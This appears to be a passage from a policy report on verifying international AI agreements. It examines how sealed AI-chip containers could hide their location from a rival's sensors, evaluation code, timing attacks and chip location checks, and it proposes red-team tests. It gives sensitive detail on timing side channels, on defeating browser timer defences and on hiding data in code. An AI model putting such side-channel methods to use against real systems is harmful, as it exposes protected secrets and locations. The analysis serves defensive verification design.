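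Tests with deliberately hidden code are a better comparison. In February 2026 the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled programs and asked AI models to find them without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half of them, and many models also reported backdoors in clean programs. Newer models are probably better, and a Prover would have the source code, which makes the task easier.

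The protection may still be weaker than these results suggest. Most of the flaws in the DARPA and Firefox work let an attacker crash or take over a program, so an AI system can prove that it has found one by making the program fail. A program that leaks a location runs without failing, so an AI system can't confirm the leak this way. A Verifier can also run the same AI systems on its code before submitting it, and rewrite the hidden part until none of them detects it. The Prover gains more from insisting on short code than from any particular tool, because a proof that covers every input is possible only when the program is small.

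### Tests the Verifier wants to keep secret

All these methods assume that the Prover can see the whole test, but the Verifier wants to keep part of it secret so that the Prover cannot prepare for it. Harack and colleagues recommend that the two sides develop the rest of the verification system as openly as possible, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

The secret content can make a seemingly harmless program reveal the data centre's location. Suppose the public code compares each minute of readings with a secret pattern and reports "fail" if they match. The Verifier says that the pattern is the vibration of a drill, but it is actually the tremor that a certain quarry would produce at a certain base. The Prover could not detect this even by reading every line of the public code.

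A Prover can deal with this by limiting the secret's size. Suppose the Verifier may choose one of 16 alarm thresholds for each of three frequency ranges. The Prover can test all 4,096 combinations on 1,000 days of recorded data in about a day with 50 processor cores. A secret pattern of 1,000 numbers has far too many possible values to test this way. But a small secret is also less useful to the Verifier, because the Prover's engineers only have to stay below the lowest threshold in each range to avoid an alarm.

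For larger secrets, Harack and colleagues suggest testing the Verifier's secret pattern. The Verifier would first send a cryptographic commitment to the pattern. The Prover would then reveal a checking program, which runs inside the neutral data centre, tries the pattern on recorded tremors and storms, and reports only whether the pattern reacts to them. The Verifier cannot change the pattern after seeing the program, so it risks exposure if the pattern reacts to anything but drilling. Each program is useful only once, since the Verifier can design its next pattern to pass it.

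The two sides could also replace the secret pattern with a public one they had developed together, and see whether the results differ more than the Verifier's description of its pattern would explain. Or they could ask experts from a neutral state to look at it. Harack and colleagues do not claim that any of this solves the problem. The Prover could design its checking program to reveal the Verifier's secrets, so somebody would have to check that program too, and so on.

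The Verifier could promise to reveal each secret pattern after the container has moved. Cankaya, drawing on earlier work in cryptography, notes that a party that wants to avoid exposure will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. The promise might deter a Verifier that planned to keep the agreement for years, but one that meant to attack soon would not care what the Prover discovered afterwards.

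If the Verifier can choose which readings to evaluate, it can test whether a suspected base is the real location by setting off a blast and choosing readings from the minute when the tremor would reach that base. The two sides can prevent this by choosing the readings at random together. Each commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which readings the program checks.

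### Hardware supplied by the Verifier

The Verifier will want to build some of the sensors itself, since it has little reason to trust readings from the Prover's. Such a sensor could contain a hidden satellite navigation receiver, because the chip is only a few millimetres across. Well-made radio shielding would make the receiver useless, since even a good one loses the satellites' weak signals behind a barrier that reduces them by about 40 dB.

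A hidden motion sensor could track the container without any outside signal by starting from the inspection facility, whose position both sides know, and adding up every turn and change of speed. In 2012 Han and colleagues showed that the accelerometer in an ordinary phone, combined with a road map, could locate a car to within about 200 metres. The accelerometer in a container's tamper sensor might be able to do the same without any hidden parts, so the Prover should keep its readings from the journey out of every evaluation. Bumps in the road would constantly set off a 0.1 alarm anyway, so the Verifier would have to rely on other sensors, such as wires or a conductive mesh, until the container arrived.

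The Prover can search for hidden parts by taking randomly chosen sensors apart, as in the proposals for nuclear information barriers. Suppose the Verifier delivers 20 identical units, and the Prover picks two at random to install in the container and dismantles the other 18. If the Verifier rigged one unit, there is a 90 per cent chance that the Prover will dismantle it. An extra antenna or motion sensor should be visible under a microscope. The Verifier may object that the Prover will learn how to imitate its sensors.

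Changes inside a chip are much harder to find. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the impurities in its silicon, without adding components or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the difference. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side treat every foreign-made processor as untrustworthy, even after an inspection.

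It is safer for the Prover to assume that the Verifier's sensor has determined its own location, and to control what the sensor can send. If the gateway can recalculate every commitment and each message has only one valid signature, the sensor has no freedom in what it transmits. It can still withhold answers, which the Prover can count, and vary exactly when it answers.

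## Hiding the timing of events

Even sensors that work as intended reveal location through timing, because a tremor takes longer to reach a more distant container. Harack and colleagues suggest obscuring the exact timing of events inside the enclosure, so that the evaluation code cannot measure how the container reacts to an event the Verifier has caused. They do not say how, but a Prover can choose from several methods.

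| Method | What it hides | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse time stamps | The second within a minute, or the minute within an hour | Which minute or hour an event fell in |
| Random delays | The exact time of any single event | The average over many events |
| Batches | When each reading left the sensor | The order and spacing of readings within a batch |
| Reports at a fixed rate | Anything the flow of messages would reveal | Anything their content reveals |
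| Dummy events | Which spikes came from outside | Spikes that keep following the Verifier's events at the same interval |
| Release after the container has moved | The current location | Earlier locations |

Tamper evidence rarely depends on exact times. The Verifier mainly needs to know that no reading is missing, which it can check if the sensor numbers its records and each commitment also covers the previous one. If somebody drilled into the wall, the Verifier would lose little by learning only the hour in which it happened.

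### Why removing the clock is not enough

The Verifier can time tremors fairly accurately with its own clock, even if the Prover leaves the clock out of the container. It only needs the container to send a message whenever the accelerometer registers a tremor, so that it can record when the message arrives. The unknown network delay replaces clock error as a source of uncertainty, but messages usually cross a country's networks in tens of milliseconds. If the Verifier misjudges the delay by 50 milliseconds, its distance estimate is wrong by 300 metres for a ground wave and by 17 metres for sound.

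The Prover can prevent this by having its gateway send one message of the same length every minute, whether or not anything has happened. This also stops a rigged sensor from signalling by answering late. However, if the message shows that a tremor has occurred since the last one, the Verifier still learns the minute in which it happened, as it would from a coarse time stamp.

Sending an hour of readings in one batch has a similar effect, but only if the batch leaves out the order and spacing of the readings. Otherwise the Verifier can look for the crackle of a lightning stroke followed by its thunder and use the gap between them to work out how far away the lightning was, even without knowing when either occurred. Sending only the highest reading of the hour avoids this problem.

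### Finding the edge of a time bin

A coarse time stamp sorts events into bins, such as the minutes of the day, so one event gives only a rough distance. Suppose the Verifier sets off a large explosion at exactly 12:00, and the container records the sound in the minute that starts at 12:03. The sound travelled for between 180 and 240 seconds, so the container is 62 to 82 kilometres away. The Verifier can narrow this range considerably by choosing the times of further events.

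The Verifier sets off the next explosion in the same place at 13:00:30. If the sound takes less than 210 seconds, it arrives before 13:04 and the container records it in the minute that starts at 13:03. If it takes longer, the recorded minute is 13:04. Either answer halves the range of possible travel times, and the Verifier can choose the next moment so as to halve it again. After n more explosions the remaining uncertainty is

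60 seconds ÷ 2ⁿ

Ten explosions reduce the uncertainty in the arrival time to 0.06 seconds, which corresponds to a distance of about 20 metres. Hourly bins would require only about six more explosions. Very long bins give no further protection, because the Verifier can time each event so that its signal arrives close to the end of a bin. A ground wave takes at most 167 seconds to cross a country 1,000 kilometres wide, so the Verifier can use eight blasts from one place to measure the distance to within about 4 kilometres, even if the container reports only once a day.

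In practice, the weather would prevent the Verifier from getting close to a precision of 20 metres. A wind that changes the speed of sound by 3 per cent shifts the sound's arrival time by about six seconds over 70 kilometres. Three explosions already reduce the uncertainty to 7.5 seconds, so more would help little unless the Verifier knew the wind along the path.

Halving also weakens the protection that recording only whole seconds gives against electromagnetic pulses. Seventeen well-timed pulses would locate the edge of a second to within 8 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 2.3 kilometres. This works only if the container's clock stays accurate to a few microseconds throughout. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by that much within seconds, so a Prover has a reason to install a cheap clock.

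A Verifier that cannot choose when blasts occur can still use those at a working quarry. Waves from some blasts will arrive just before the end of a minute and others just after. If the blast times are random, the remaining uncertainty after n blasts averages 120 ÷ (n + 1) seconds. After a hundred blasts it averages about 1.2 seconds, enough for a ground wave to travel about 7 kilometres.

### Random and fixed delays

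The Prover can defeat halving by holding back the record of each event for a random time of up to a minute. An event close to the edge of a bin then falls on either side by chance. But the delays average 30 seconds, so the Verifier can average the recorded times of many events and subtract 30. If all delays are equally likely, the typical error after n events is

60 seconds ÷ √(12 × n)

The Verifier can estimate the travel time more accurately by using only the shortest and longest intervals it has measured. Every delay is between zero and 60 seconds, so the midpoint of those two intervals is close to the travel time plus 30 seconds. The table compares the two methods for sound.

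| Events | Error when averaging all intervals | Error when using the shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 s, or 1.9 km | 3.7 s, or 1.3 km |
| 100 | 1.7 s, or 600 m | 0.4 s, or 140 m |
| 1,000 | 0.5 s, or 190 m | 0.04 s, or 15 m |

A Prover should therefore make very short and very long delays rare, so that the extremes are less informative. Using one-minute time stamps in addition to the random delays also helps. The error after 100 events can then be as large as 3 seconds, which corresponds to about a kilometre.

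The Prover has to give all the readings of one event the same random delay. A tremor that lasts 30 seconds produces 3,000 readings on an accelerometer that takes 100 a second. If each reading had its own delay, the Verifier could average the delays and reduce the error to about 0.3 seconds. Using one delay per event requires the device to recognise an event before it can hide its timing. Giving each hour of data a single delay is simpler, but the time between two events in the same hour then stays unchanged.

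A fixed secret delay offers almost no protection. It shifts every travel time equally, as a clock error would, so the Verifier can remove it by using one more event. A Verifier that is already correcting for clock error does not need the extra event, because it can treat the delay and the clock error as a single error.

The Prover also has to choose the random numbers and keep them secret. A Verifier that built the random number generator may be able to predict each delay and subtract it.

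These calculations assume that the container registers every event and stays in one place, and that the Verifier knows the wave speed. A Verifier that sets off one blast a day needs more than three months for 100 events. If the container moves every month, the Verifier gets about 30 events at each site, and averaging them leaves an error of 3.2 seconds, or 1.1 kilometres for sound. If the Verifier sees only a pass or fail, most events will leave no trace. Errors from changes in the wind may average out, but more blasts from the same quarry will not correct a wrong estimate of the wave speed in the local rock.

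### Dummy events

The Prover could also fill the record with false spikes, for instance by installing a loudspeaker and a shaking device in the container. It cannot add them to the data later, because the readings would no longer match the commitments.

Suppose the false spikes come at random times, once a minute on average, and the Verifier measures the delay between an explosion and each spike to the nearest second. It sets off an explosion within 100 kilometres of the container, so the sound must arrive within about 290 seconds. In that time the container records about five false spikes. When the Verifier repeats the explosion in the same place, the real spike has the same delay as before, but the chance that any false spike does is about 8 per cent. Two or three explosions are therefore usually enough to identify the real spike.

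False spikes would have to come almost every second to hide the real ones. The sensor would then have great trouble detecting a drill, so the Prover might as well ask for a less sensitive sensor.

### Fuzzy time and browser clocks

Computer scientists have worked for decades on hiding time from attackers. *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times* (Kohlbrenner and Shacham, 2016) describes a timing attack as a comparison of two clocks, one whose speed depends on a secret and one that ticks steadily. For a container, a tremor's arrival time depends on the secret location, and the Verifier's own clock can serve as the steady one.

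They trace the main defence to the VAX security kernel, which Digital Equipment Corporation developed in the 1980s so that programs with different levels of secrecy could share one computer. The project aimed for A1, the US government's highest security rating at the time. A program with access to secrets could signal to another by using shared equipment more or less heavily, which changed how fast the other program ran. Wei-Ming Hu's solution, called fuzzy time, made every clock that a program could observe slightly irregular, including indirect clocks such as the moment when a disk finished an operation. Digital abandoned the product in 1990 without selling it.

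The idea returned with web browsers, which run programs from the pages people visit. In 2015 researchers showed that such a program could spy on the user by timing how quickly the computer's memory responded. Chrome and Firefox then rounded the clock available to web pages to 5 microseconds. Tor Browser, which is designed to keep its users anonymous, had already rounded its clock to 100 milliseconds.

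Kohlbrenner and Shacham got around the rounding with a program that counts as fast as it can between two ticks of the coarse clock, reaching about 1.9 million in 100 milliseconds. The program then waits for a tick, runs the operation being timed, and counts from the end of the operation to the next tick. The number of counts missing from a full interval shows how long the operation took. With a 100-millisecond clock, the average measurement over 100 runs was 3.33 milliseconds for an operation that took 3.03 milliseconds, and 0.56 for one that took 0.30.

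Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues tested this method in several browsers in *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* (2017). They also developed edge thresholding, which shows only which of two operations is slower. The program adds the same amount of extra work after each operation, and increases that amount until the slower operation runs past one more clock tick than the faster one. This resembles the Verifier's search for the edge of a minute. In one test, the operations differed by 0.9 microseconds and the clock ticked every 10 microseconds. Edge thresholding identified more than 80 per cent of the operations correctly and none wrongly.

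| Browser | Clock available to web pages | Resolution recovered by counting | Smallest difference found by edge thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 5 microseconds | 500 nanoseconds | 2 nanoseconds |
| Chrome | 5 microseconds | 500 nanoseconds | 15 nanoseconds |
| Edge | 1 microsecond | 350 nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds |
| Tor Browser | 100 milliseconds | 15 microseconds | 2 nanoseconds |
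| Fuzzyfox | 100 milliseconds | None | None |

Kohlbrenner and Shacham built fuzzy time into a version of Firefox called Fuzzyfox. Its main clock ticks at irregular moments, and neither method worked on it. But Schwarz and colleagues found that programs could still use other parts of Fuzzyfox as clocks. Messages between two parts of the same program gave a resolution of 0.76 milliseconds, and a counter in memory that both parts could read gave a resolution of 2 nanoseconds.

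Fuzzyfox did not address the problem of shared memory, as Ritter (2020) noted in *Intent to Remove*, which announced Mozilla's plan to remove the Fuzzyfox code from Firefox. Even without shared memory, attackers can build precise timers. *Hacky Racers* (2022) describes some that exploit a processor's ability to work on several instructions at once. According to *SoK*, a review of browser timers, browser makers later changed their defences to stop a newer kind of attack, which made some older attacks possible again.

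A container's timing should be easier to protect than a browser's. A program in a browser can repeat its measurement thousands of times in a few minutes, while a Verifier with explosives may get one attempt a day. A browser also has far more features that can act as clocks than a container has sensors, and the two sides could list everything in the container that changes at a steady rate. The list would include less obvious items, such as the mains frequency, which the Verifier can compare with its own recordings, and the numbers on the records, if the sensor produces records at regular intervals.

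A computer's clock can also leak information, because its speed changes slightly with temperature. *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services* concerns web servers that use the Tor network to hide their location. In one recording, the clock drifted irregularly by up to about 2 milliseconds over little more than a day while the temperature varied by about half a degree. The researchers measured such drifts more precisely by requesting time stamps just as the server's clock ticked, which reduces the rounding error.

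A Verifier that received precise time stamps from a container could use them to roughly estimate the temperature and compare it with weather records. Heat from the chips would distort these estimates, and sending messages at fixed times would prevent the Verifier from choosing when to sample the clock.

### Liveness pings

Most sensor readings can wait, but a liveness ping needs a prompt answer. The round-trip time, from sending the ping to receiving the answer, limits how far away the hardware can be:

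distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit for a 10-millisecond answer from 1,500 kilometres to 1,000. But the Verifier cannot be certain that the Prover uses fibre all the way. Each ping places the hardware inside a circle around the machine that sent it. Pings from several machines narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap.

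The Prover can loosen the limit by delaying its answers. Any two places on Earth are at most about 20,000 kilometres apart, so an answer that takes 134 milliseconds or longer is compatible with every location. The Verifier wants quick answers, but answers that took half a second would serve it almost as well, because opening a sealed container and altering a chip would take much longer than the few seconds between pings.

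Adding a random delay to each answer is a poor defence when the Verifier can ping often, even though ordinary variation in network traffic would blur the Verifier's measurements. Suppose the Prover's gateway delayed each answer by a random time of up to 200 milliseconds. With a ping every five seconds, the Verifier would receive 17,280 answers a day, and the shortest of the random delays would probably be about 0.01 milliseconds, equivalent to less than 2 kilometres.

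The gateway should instead record when each ping enters the Prover's network and release the answer exactly half a second later. The Verifier then measures only the distance to the gateway, which can be at a public address. The container cannot apply this delay, because its answers would still have to travel back to the gateway, and the travel time would depend on the distance between them.

A half-second allowance leaves one kind of cheating undetected. The Prover could move some chips to a secret laboratory 100 kilometres away and have the container forward their pings, which would add about a millisecond. A monitoring device inside the container could detect this by sending its own pings to the chips. If it required an answer within 10 microseconds, the chips would have to be within 1.5 kilometres. The device would report only whether they had answered in time. The Verifier would have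 to trust that the Prover had not altered the device. The chips would also have to prepare their answers in advance, since most cryptographic calculations take longer than 10 microseconds.

Missing answers can also reveal the location. If a storm cuts off the power in one province and the container stops answering at the same moment, the Verifier has a strong clue. A hostile Verifier could also cause such failures by damaging cables. The Prover would benefit from a battery, a second data connection and a generous limit on how long the container may be silent before it must return for inspection.

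Licences for AI chips raise a similar problem. Under some proposals, a chip works at full capacity only while it has a valid licence, and Harack and colleagues say that a late renewal request could trigger an inspection. Frequent renewals would make tampering harder, but they would also add messages whose timing the Prover has to hide. Some schemes use offline licences, which do not need a reliable connection. A chip with a month's licence could go the whole month without sending a message, but the licence would then provide no evidence of tampering during that time.

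### Location checks built into chips

Some governments and researchers want AI chips to reveal their location, mainly to stop smuggling. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares ways of doing this. Satellite navigation can be accurate to a few metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals. The report favours timing the round trip of messages between the chip and trusted servers in known places. This locates the chip only to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but its owner cannot make a reply travel faster than light.

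A chip with a private fibre line can appear closer than it is to a system that estimates distance from typical network speeds, because data travels faster over such a line than over the busy public internet. Another weakness, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can answer from somewhere else. IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

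The idea has since moved closer to use. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for AI chips under export controls. In July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking functions and backdoors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied installing them. In December, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. It is unclear whether any government had made such checks compulsory by October 2026.

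A built-in location check would leak information about where a hidden container is, through a channel outside the monitoring agreement. The chip's answers might go to its manufacturer or to a regulator in the Verifier's country. Even if they were too imprecise to locate the container, they could show that it had moved, since IAPS suggests treating a change in a chip's usual response time as a sign of relocation. The Prover's gateway could block the check or give every answer the same response time. But IAPS also suggests investigating chips that stop reporting, and restricting or disabling those whose location nobody can verify.

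The two sides would therefore have to settle this before they sealed the container. They could disable the check during the joint inspection, or register the chips without a physical address. Under the second option, which Harack and colleagues call a "logical" location, a state publicly takes responsibility for a chip and proves by other means that the chip is still under control.

A deliberately imprecise location check might be useful to both sides. If the Prover's gateway always answered a server in the Prover's capital after exactly 10 milliseconds, the answers would show that the chips were within 1,500 kilometres of the capital, but not where. For a large country, this would be some evidence that the container had not gone abroad.

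### Releasing data after the container has moved

The Prover can withhold the readings until the location they might reveal is out of date, rather than hide where they come from. The container still sends its commitments immediately, but the readings go to the neutral data centre only after the container has left the site. If the evaluation then leaks a location, the container is no longer there. Harack and colleagues do not list this defence, but commitments make it possible because they let the Prover choose when to reveal the data.

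The container has to get far enough away before the release. After one hour at 60 kilometres per hour, it could be anywhere within an area of about 11,000 square kilometres, and after ten hours, about 1.1 million. The actual area is smaller because the container needs roads, power and guards.

If the Prover released data right after every move, the Verifier would know which days' satellite pictures to search for lorries. A fixed delay avoids this. For example, the Prover could release every reading exactly 60 days after the sensors recorded it, and move the container at irregular intervals of less than 60 days, so that no released reading came from the current site. If snow or a broken lorry prevented the container from moving in time, the Prover would have to either postpone a release, which would show that the container had not moved, or release data from a site it was still using.

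Old locations can still help an attacker. If the Prover rotates a container among ten prepared sites, a Verifier that learns all ten can watch them by satellite or attack them together. Using a new site every time would avoid this, but each one needs a power supply and a data connection. Frequent moves also shake the shielding and servers and expose the container on the road. The Prover cannot delay liveness pings until a move, so it still has to disguise their timing.

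Because of the delay, the Verifier detects violations late. How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Suppose the Prover breaks into a container with 72 modern AI chips and uses them for a forbidden training run. At an effective speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 60 days, slightly more than it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. One container is therefore a minor risk. A thousand containers could perform far more operations than outside estimates of the number used to train GPT-4, if their data connections were fast enough for them to work together.

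Harack and colleagues accept some delay in checking training. They acknowledge that a Prover could finish a forbidden training run before anyone noticed, but say that Provers may strongly want the delay and that an agreement could start with delayed checks and later move to earlier ones. They are more worried about the use of finished models, because even a small amount of use might help create a biological or cyber weapon. A container near the front would mostly run finished models. If the agreement forbade using them to plan a cyber attack, the Verifier might receive proof of a violation two months after the attack.

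## Combining the defences, and agreements that need less data

No single defence hides a container's location, but a Prover would use several at once, and one may block a signal that gets past another. In this example, a container holding a microphone, an accelerometer and a power sensor is somewhere in a country 1,000 kilometres across, with an area of a million square kilometres. The Verifier can arrange quarry blasts, wait for storms and earthquakes, and look up the weather anywhere. The illustrative figures below combine rough estimates for each defence with some guesses, and assume that blasts stand out clearly against the fan noise.

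### One container, five defences

Without any defences, the Verifier receives raw readings with exact times. Distant blasts give it a rough position. Blasts at quarries about 30 kilometres from the container then narrow this to within 2 kilometres, which leaves 13 square kilometres to search.

The Prover first welds the container shut, converts its power supply and parks it in a concrete building. Radio signals, electromagnetic pulses and most thunder no longer reach the sensors, but tremors still reach them through the floor. The Verifier's location estimate is still accurate to 2 kilometres. The Verifier has lost only the pulse it could have used to correct the container's clock, and one more blast makes up for that.

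Next, the Prover replaces the microphone and accelerometer with a sensor that physically cannot record vibrations below 50,000 hertz. Distant blasts and tremors no longer register, but the outside temperature still affects the readings. The cooling system works harder on hot days, which changes the fan noise and the container's power use. Such data have been used to locate air-conditioned homes to within about 17 kilometres. In a container, the chips' changing workload would hide much of this effect, so suppose that several months of readings give a position to within 50 kilometres.

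The third defence is to process the readings in a neutral data centre that releases only "pass" or "fail" once a day. If the evaluation code works as agreed, the Verifier learns almost nothing about the location. A rigged program could still use the daily reports to send the location, but only as precisely as the readings reveal it. The readings narrow it to one of about 127 areas in the country, each of 7,900 square kilometres, so identifying the right one takes seven reports. With the old accelerometer still in place, the same program could send the location to within 2 kilometres in 17 reports.

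Code inspection removes the rigged program if the inspectors find it. The Verifier's best remaining clue is a long power cut that takes the container offline along with the rest of its region. Finally, the Prover holds back all readings for 60 days and moves the container at shorter intervals. This delay doesn't hide the power cut, because the Verifier immediately notices missing answers to liveness pings.

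| Defences in place | What still reveals the location | Best estimate | Area left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything the sensors record | Within 2 km | 13 km² |
| Shielding | Tremors, very low sound, outside temperature | Within 2 km | 13 km² |
| High-frequency sensor as well | Outside temperature | Within 50 km | 7,900 km² |
| Pass or fail only as well | Outside temperature, if the code is rigged | Within 50 km | 7,900 km² |
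| Inspected code as well | Long power cuts | One region | 100,000 km² |
| Delayed release as well | Long power cuts | One region | 100,000 km² |

In this example the choice of sensor matters most, since it makes the search area 600 times larger. Delayed release protects the Prover if another defence fails, although it appears to add nothing here. If the sensor's filter were faulty and somebody stole the readings from the neutral data centre, the Verifier would have an accurate position for a place that the container had already left.

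These areas hide the location less well than their size suggests. If the Verifier has a list of 16 likely bases spread evenly over the country, there is one for every 62,500 square kilometres. An estimate to within 50 kilometres then usually leaves a single base, and a region of 100,000 square kilometres contains one or two. Either a generator that starts when the grid fails or a site that is not on any list of likely bases would therefore help this Prover more than better shielding.

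### Which defences fail together

Harack and colleagues recommend parallel verification mechanisms because a cheating Prover would have to defeat all of them. If the Prover has a 20 per cent chance of defeating one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of defeating another, it has a 1 per cent chance of defeating both, provided the two fail independently. Some of the defences that protect a location do not meet this condition.

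Restricted processing and code inspection both depend on the computer in the neutral data centre. If a hardware flaw lets the Verifier read its memory, the readings are exposed even if the program releases only one word and the Prover has read every line of its code. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a flaw and an independent 5 per cent chance that inspectors miss a trick in the code. Either failure is enough to expose the readings, so the risk is 14.5 per cent. It would be 0.5 per cent only if both had to fail.

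If a sensor never records the tremor, nobody has to trust the computer or the code to keep it secret. If the sensor's filter has a 10 per cent chance of letting tremors through, the combined risk falls from 14.5 to about 1.5 per cent. The Prover can also check the filter in its own laboratory before the container leaves, which is much easier than proving that a modern processor has no flaws. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any hardware or software has vulnerabilities unless it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny.

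The Prover's network gateway is another shared weak point. It checks the commitments, blocks hidden messages in signatures, and evens out the timing of the pings. Hackers who took it over could disable these protections, and might also learn where the container's traffic comes from. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that participants in an AI verification workshop discussed how such equipment must not give attackers new ways in.

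Duplicating equipment can reduce dependence on one manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest passing everything through two security processors, each made by a different bloc of countries, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also suggest placing one bloc's tamper-proof enclosure inside the other's, to protect the part that compares the outputs. This makes it hard for either bloc to falsify a result or add a message to it. But both processors have to read the secret data, so adding the second gives the Prover another device that could leak the data by some other route.

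MIRI argues that layered defences favour the defender when the adversary has to stay hidden, because a single detection defeats it. A Prover that is trying to cheat is in this position. MIRI contrasts this with ordinary cybersecurity, where the defender guards a secret and may lose it through a single mistake. A data centre's hidden location is this kind of secret. Adding layers of defence around one sensor helps protect the location, but adding more sensors does not.

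### A joint test before deployment

The two sides could settle much of this by experiment before either hides any real hardware. They would place containers at sites unknown to a red team playing the hostile Verifier. The red team would receive the same reports as a real Verifier, say one a day for 90 days, and could use an agreed number of blasts as well as any natural events. At the end, the team would divide the country into squares and rank them from most to least likely to hold the container. The result is the area the team would have to search, in that order, to reach it.

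Without useful information from the reports, the red team would on average reach the container halfway through its list, or sooner if it guessed that containers stand near bases. The organisers therefore need to compare genuine reports with false ones. For some of the containers, they could secretly give the red team reports from a different place, then check whether the genuine reports led to smaller search areas. They should also repeat the test with one defence removed at a time, because testing all five together would not show which ones were effective.

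A handful of containers would not be enough. If the red team may search 1 per cent of the country and finds none of ten containers, its true chance of finding any given container could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 placements, the limit falls to about 10 per cent if it again finds none. The organisers could reach 30 placements by moving a few containers several times. They should report the worst cases as well as the average, since a Prover would be unlikely to accept a system that revealed the location of one container in ten to within a kilometre.

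A second team should try to break into the same containers with the same sensor settings. Otherwise the Prover could pass the location test with sensors that aren't sensitive enough to detect drilling. In 1967, the US government's Field Test 34 similarly tested both detection and secrecy. Teams of inspectors with different degrees of access watched real and fake nuclear weapons being dismantled, while the organisers recorded how much classified information the inspectors could pick up. Greater access helped the inspectors spot fakes but also exposed more secrets.

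Another precedent, which resembles the search itself, is a five-week exercise held in Jordan in 2014 by the organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Inspectors searched almost 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a simulated nuclear explosion. They could bring in equipment and walk the ground, whereas a red team looking for a container would have only its reports and public data. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, Tim Fist cites the seismic monitoring behind that treaty as a technology that made an agreement possible, though seismology is also among the main threats to keeping a container hidden.

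AI verification has not yet had exercises on that scale. About 40 people attended Cankaya's two-day workshop in Berkeley, where they discussed small demonstrations of network taps and secure evaluation computers built from off-the-shelf parts. IFP, an American think tank, recommends hardware testbeds, prize competitions and building a fully verifiable data centre. A prize for locating a container would fit into such a programme and cost little compared with the data centre.

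A hostile Verifier might hold back its best methods during a joint test. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that attackers can rehearse in secret on copies of the equipment and then use only the attacks that have proved reliable. The Prover should therefore also run its own tests, with its own seismologists and hackers. It also has to know exactly how sensitive every sensor is, so it could not accept MIRI's suggestion that a Verifier might deter cheating by keeping the full sensitivity of its sensors secret. A red team that finds the containers proves that the defences are inadequate, but if it fails, a better team might still have succeeded.

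### Agreements that need less data

If the remaining leak is too large, the two sides can agree to exchange less data. Harack and colleagues think that even aggregate data could reassure states that refuse to commit to every byte. Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak the data that a chip is processing. Harack and colleagues consider this infeasible with aggregated readings, and a total still gives a good estimate of how much computing took place. To hide the effect of the weather as well, the total would have to cover far more than a day, perhaps a month. But a container running a permitted model around the clock may use as much power as one training a forbidden model.

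An agreement could also drop most sensors and monitor only the data connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all the data that pass through, and an auditor can later require the data behind a particular hash to be checked in a privacy-preserving facility. Hashes of network traffic don't record thunder or earth tremors, so only their timing could reveal a location. But the taps cannot detect whether somebody has opened the container and connected a new wire that bypasses them, so the Verifier would still want some evidence that the walls are intact.

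#### Containers that only run models

The Verifier would also need less data if models were developed only at known sites and hidden containers were used only to run them. Harack and colleagues have in mind two states that believe developing AI, rather than using finished models, could shift power between them. Judging from history, they think states resist detailed rules on how they use their weapons but are somewhat more willing to accept limits on what they build in peacetime.

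The Verifier could check such a rule with very little data, because engineers can build the rule into the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text a model produces, but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a model across several sites. After the joint inspection, the Verifier needs to confirm only that nobody has altered the wiring, which it could do by checking a signature from an intact conductive mesh.

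Harack and colleagues cite calculations that the connection would have to be limited to around 1 megabit per second to make large training runs about a hundred times harder, even after expected advances in training methods. At that speed, loading a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 13 days. The army could avoid this delay for models it loaded before the engineers sealed the container, but not for later ones.

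The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports the other part of the agreement, noting that large-scale development needs big clusters, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The agreement's weak point is its assumption that running models does not shift power. Harack and colleagues themselves observe that newer "reasoning" models depend much more on the computing they use while answering. A state that feared a rival's existing models more than its future ones would gain little from this agreement.

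#### Inspections instead of data streams

A container could also send no data while hidden and return for inspection every few months. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Engineers could look for broken seals and read a log stored inside the container. In a similar proposal for autonomous weapons, the owner would submit logs for neutral analysis later, possibly after a war has ended.

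This removes live location leakage, though satellites could still follow the container home. But the Verifier would learn of a break-in months late, and a Prover that had decided to leave the agreement would not bring the container back. A compromise for the weapons would also suit containers. Once a week, the Prover would send one message containing a single hash that commits to the records of the whole fleet. The hash need not reveal how many containers there are, and it stops the Prover from rewriting the logs before the inspection.

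#### Keeping military hardware apart, or leaving it out

States could avoid the problem by keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector sees little that is secret when walking past racks of AI chips, but may see a great deal when walking past advanced weapons. Separate sites would allow ordinary inspections and make hidden containers unnecessary. But the sites would be at known addresses, like the data centres that Iranian drones hit, and a unit at the front might lose its connection to them when it needed it most.

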